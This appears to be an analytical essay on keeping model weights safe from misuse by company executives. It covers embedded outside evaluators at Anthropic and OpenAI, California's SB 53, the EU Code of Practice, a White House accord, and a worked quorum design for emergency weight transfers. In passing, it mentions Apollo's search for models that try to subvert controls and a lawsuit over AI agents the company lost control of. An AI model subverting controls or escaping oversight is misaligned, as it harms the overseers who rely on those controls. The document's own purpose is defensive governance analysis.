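Anthropic was the first to start, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic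 can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for catching misuse by an executive, because an engineer who is uneasy about an executive's order can mention it to someone nearby who doesn't work for that executive.

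Six evaluators can't watch everything, though. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get far larger teams. He works for a security company, but his point about numbers is sound. Evaluators who found emergency uses only by chance would miss many, so the company should automatically send them every alarm about the weights.

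Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

OpenAI's version is much narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

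These pilots are worthwhile, but they examine models rather than how managers behave. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes them but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The restrictions on talking to staff matter even more for catching an executive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined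 to confirm something.

Suppose a storage engineer wants to tell Apollo that an executive had her copy some weights. If she isn't on the list, her employer finds out before she can talk to Apollo. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the programme retreats from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for firing them involved improperly sharing information in work with outsiders. That would make other staff more cautious, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

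OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

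An executive at either company could decline to renew an evaluator's contract, but not secretly, since the evaluators can publicly describe the limits on their work and suddenly excluding them would attract attention. This protects the public better than a purely internal review, but it protects the weights only if the evaluators find out in time.

Anthropic has also promised a policy proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. On 24 November, Anthropic still listed it as due on 15 December 2026.

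### Whether a CEO's order makes it authorised

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives these promises some legal force. It applies to developers of the largest models and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An executive is plainly an internal party, and the wording covers both copying weights and fine-tuning away a model's refusals.

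The act requires a description of security practices but doesn't prescribe a quorum, an outside custodian or an alarm. It also doesn't define "unauthorized", so the company's own rules determine what counts as authorised. If the framework lets management decide who may copy weights, an order from the CEO arguably authorises the copy. If the framework requires two approvals from people outside the CEO's control, copying the weights on the CEO's order alone would put the company in breach.

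Under corporate law, a chief executive's authority comes from the board, which can limit it. If the board resolved that no officer may approve an export alone, a chief executive who ordered one without a second approval would exceed that authority. Employees would have to know about the resolution, so the export system should show it to anyone who tries to start an export.

Federal computer-crime law is less helpful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. An executive with permission to access the weights might have a similar defence, although he could still face claims over trade secrets or his duties to the company. Removing that permission would therefore weaken this defence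 as well as restrict his access.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. This closes the kind of gap that Anthropic's policy leaves for reports about the CEO. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage engineer might not qualify and may have to rely on California's general law protecting employees who report violations.

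The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalty alone would hardly deter an executive who wanted a private copy of a valuable model. A lawsuit and the publicity could hurt more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents involving AI agents, not executives, in which the state says the company lost control of its systems.

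The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about insiders. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that takes insider threats into account, and they can meet it with the measures listed in the code or with alternatives that achieve the same result. The listed measures include a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, background checks, and an audit at least every six months of who has access. The code doesn't require that anyone outside the company receive the alerts, so an executive in charge of security could still control the response.

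President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

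The accord's controls cover how models behave, including whether they hack into systems, but the text doesn't mention executives who bypass the controls. The accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Its most useful part here is the committee, because a company that has one could send it every alarm about the weights without creating a new body.

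### Objections to outside holders

Involving outsiders slows emergency access because they may be asleep, don't know the systems, and need time to verify a story. This is a strong argument against giving them any part in restarting a crashed service. It is a much weaker argument against involving them in exports, which are rarely urgent, and an alarm sent to outsiders causes no delay.

Another objection, that outsiders leak, has some force for evaluators, who need to see sensitive material to do their work. NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also keeps the embedded team's work hidden even from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects.

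A custodian who holds a key share never needs to see the weights, and the share reveals nothing about them. She does need to know that someone has asked to export a model, where it would go and why. That information is sensitive, but far less so than the model. The objection therefore shouldn't stop a company from using outside custodians, even if it restricts outside evaluators.

Coercion is harder to guard against. A government could order a custodian to hand over her share, a criminal could threaten her, or the executive could offer her other business in return for it. Spreading the shares among organisations in different countries makes all three harder, and requiring employees to take part as well prevents outsiders from opening anything alone. A delay gives a threatened custodian time to report the threat. None of this would stop a government that can compel both the company and most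 of the outsiders. A company that fears this should consider deleting the weights of its most dangerous models once it no longer needs them.

### A worked request to copy weights

Suppose that water is entering a data centre that holds the only working copy of a 1 TB model, and the engineer on duty wants to move it to a backup site. The company has encrypted the stored weights, approved the backup site in advance, and divided the key among four employees and three outsiders, two of whom must agree from each group. The requester can't count as a custodian. The request would go through these steps:

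| Step | Who acts | Who can block it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request, with the model, destination and incident number | Engineer on duty | The export system, if the destination isn't on the approved list | Security desk, board committee, outside monitor |
| 2. Confirmation that the emergency is real | An engineer from another team, using sensor data | That engineer | The same people |
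| 3. Transfer of the encrypted copy | The export system | Security desk or outside monitor | The same people, plus all custodians |
| 4. Notice period of 24 hours before anyone can use the copy | Nobody | Any director on the committee, or the outside monitor | The same people |
| 5. Opening of the copy | Two employees and two outsiders | Either group, by withholding approval | The same people |
| 6. Clean-up, with new keys and deletion of surplus copies | Storage team | Outside monitor, by keeping the case open | Post-use reviewers |
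| 7. Post-use review | An outside reviewer, with a storage engineer to explain the logs | Board committee, by rejecting an inadequate finding | Board committee, outside monitor, embedded evaluators |

Moving the data is the urgent step, so it happens before any custodian gets involved. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. It leaves an encrypted file that nobody can use yet at a site the company already trusts. Making a usable copy is the dangerous step, so it is delayed by a day. The key then goes only to servers at the backup site that prove they are running approved software, so even the custodians who open the copy never receive it in readable form.

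During the wait, the company would serve users from another model or stop the service. If people's safety depends on this particular model, all three outsiders and two employees, acting together, can shorten the wait to an hour.

The notice period also makes the quorum more reliable. If a day's warning raises each custodian's chance of being reachable from 0.8 to 0.95, access fails in about one in 130 real emergencies instead of one in eight.

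Several controls would obstruct an executive who wanted a private copy. The system rejects any request with a destination that isn't on the list, and adding one requires outside approval and its own notice period. If he declares an emergency, an engineer must still confirm that the sensors show water. Even if he pressures her and his four employees into helping, he also needs the cooperation of two outsiders, and three people he doesn't employ will have had a day to ask him why. He can tell the security desk to ignore the alert, but the monitor and the committee have the same record. He can't close the case himself, because the monitor keeps it open until the committee accepts a finding.

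An executive who chooses the monitor, the outside custodians and the committee members could fill all three roles with friends over a year or two, which would weaken these controls. The company should therefore have the committee appoint the custodians and the monitor for fixed terms, and publish any early dismissal.
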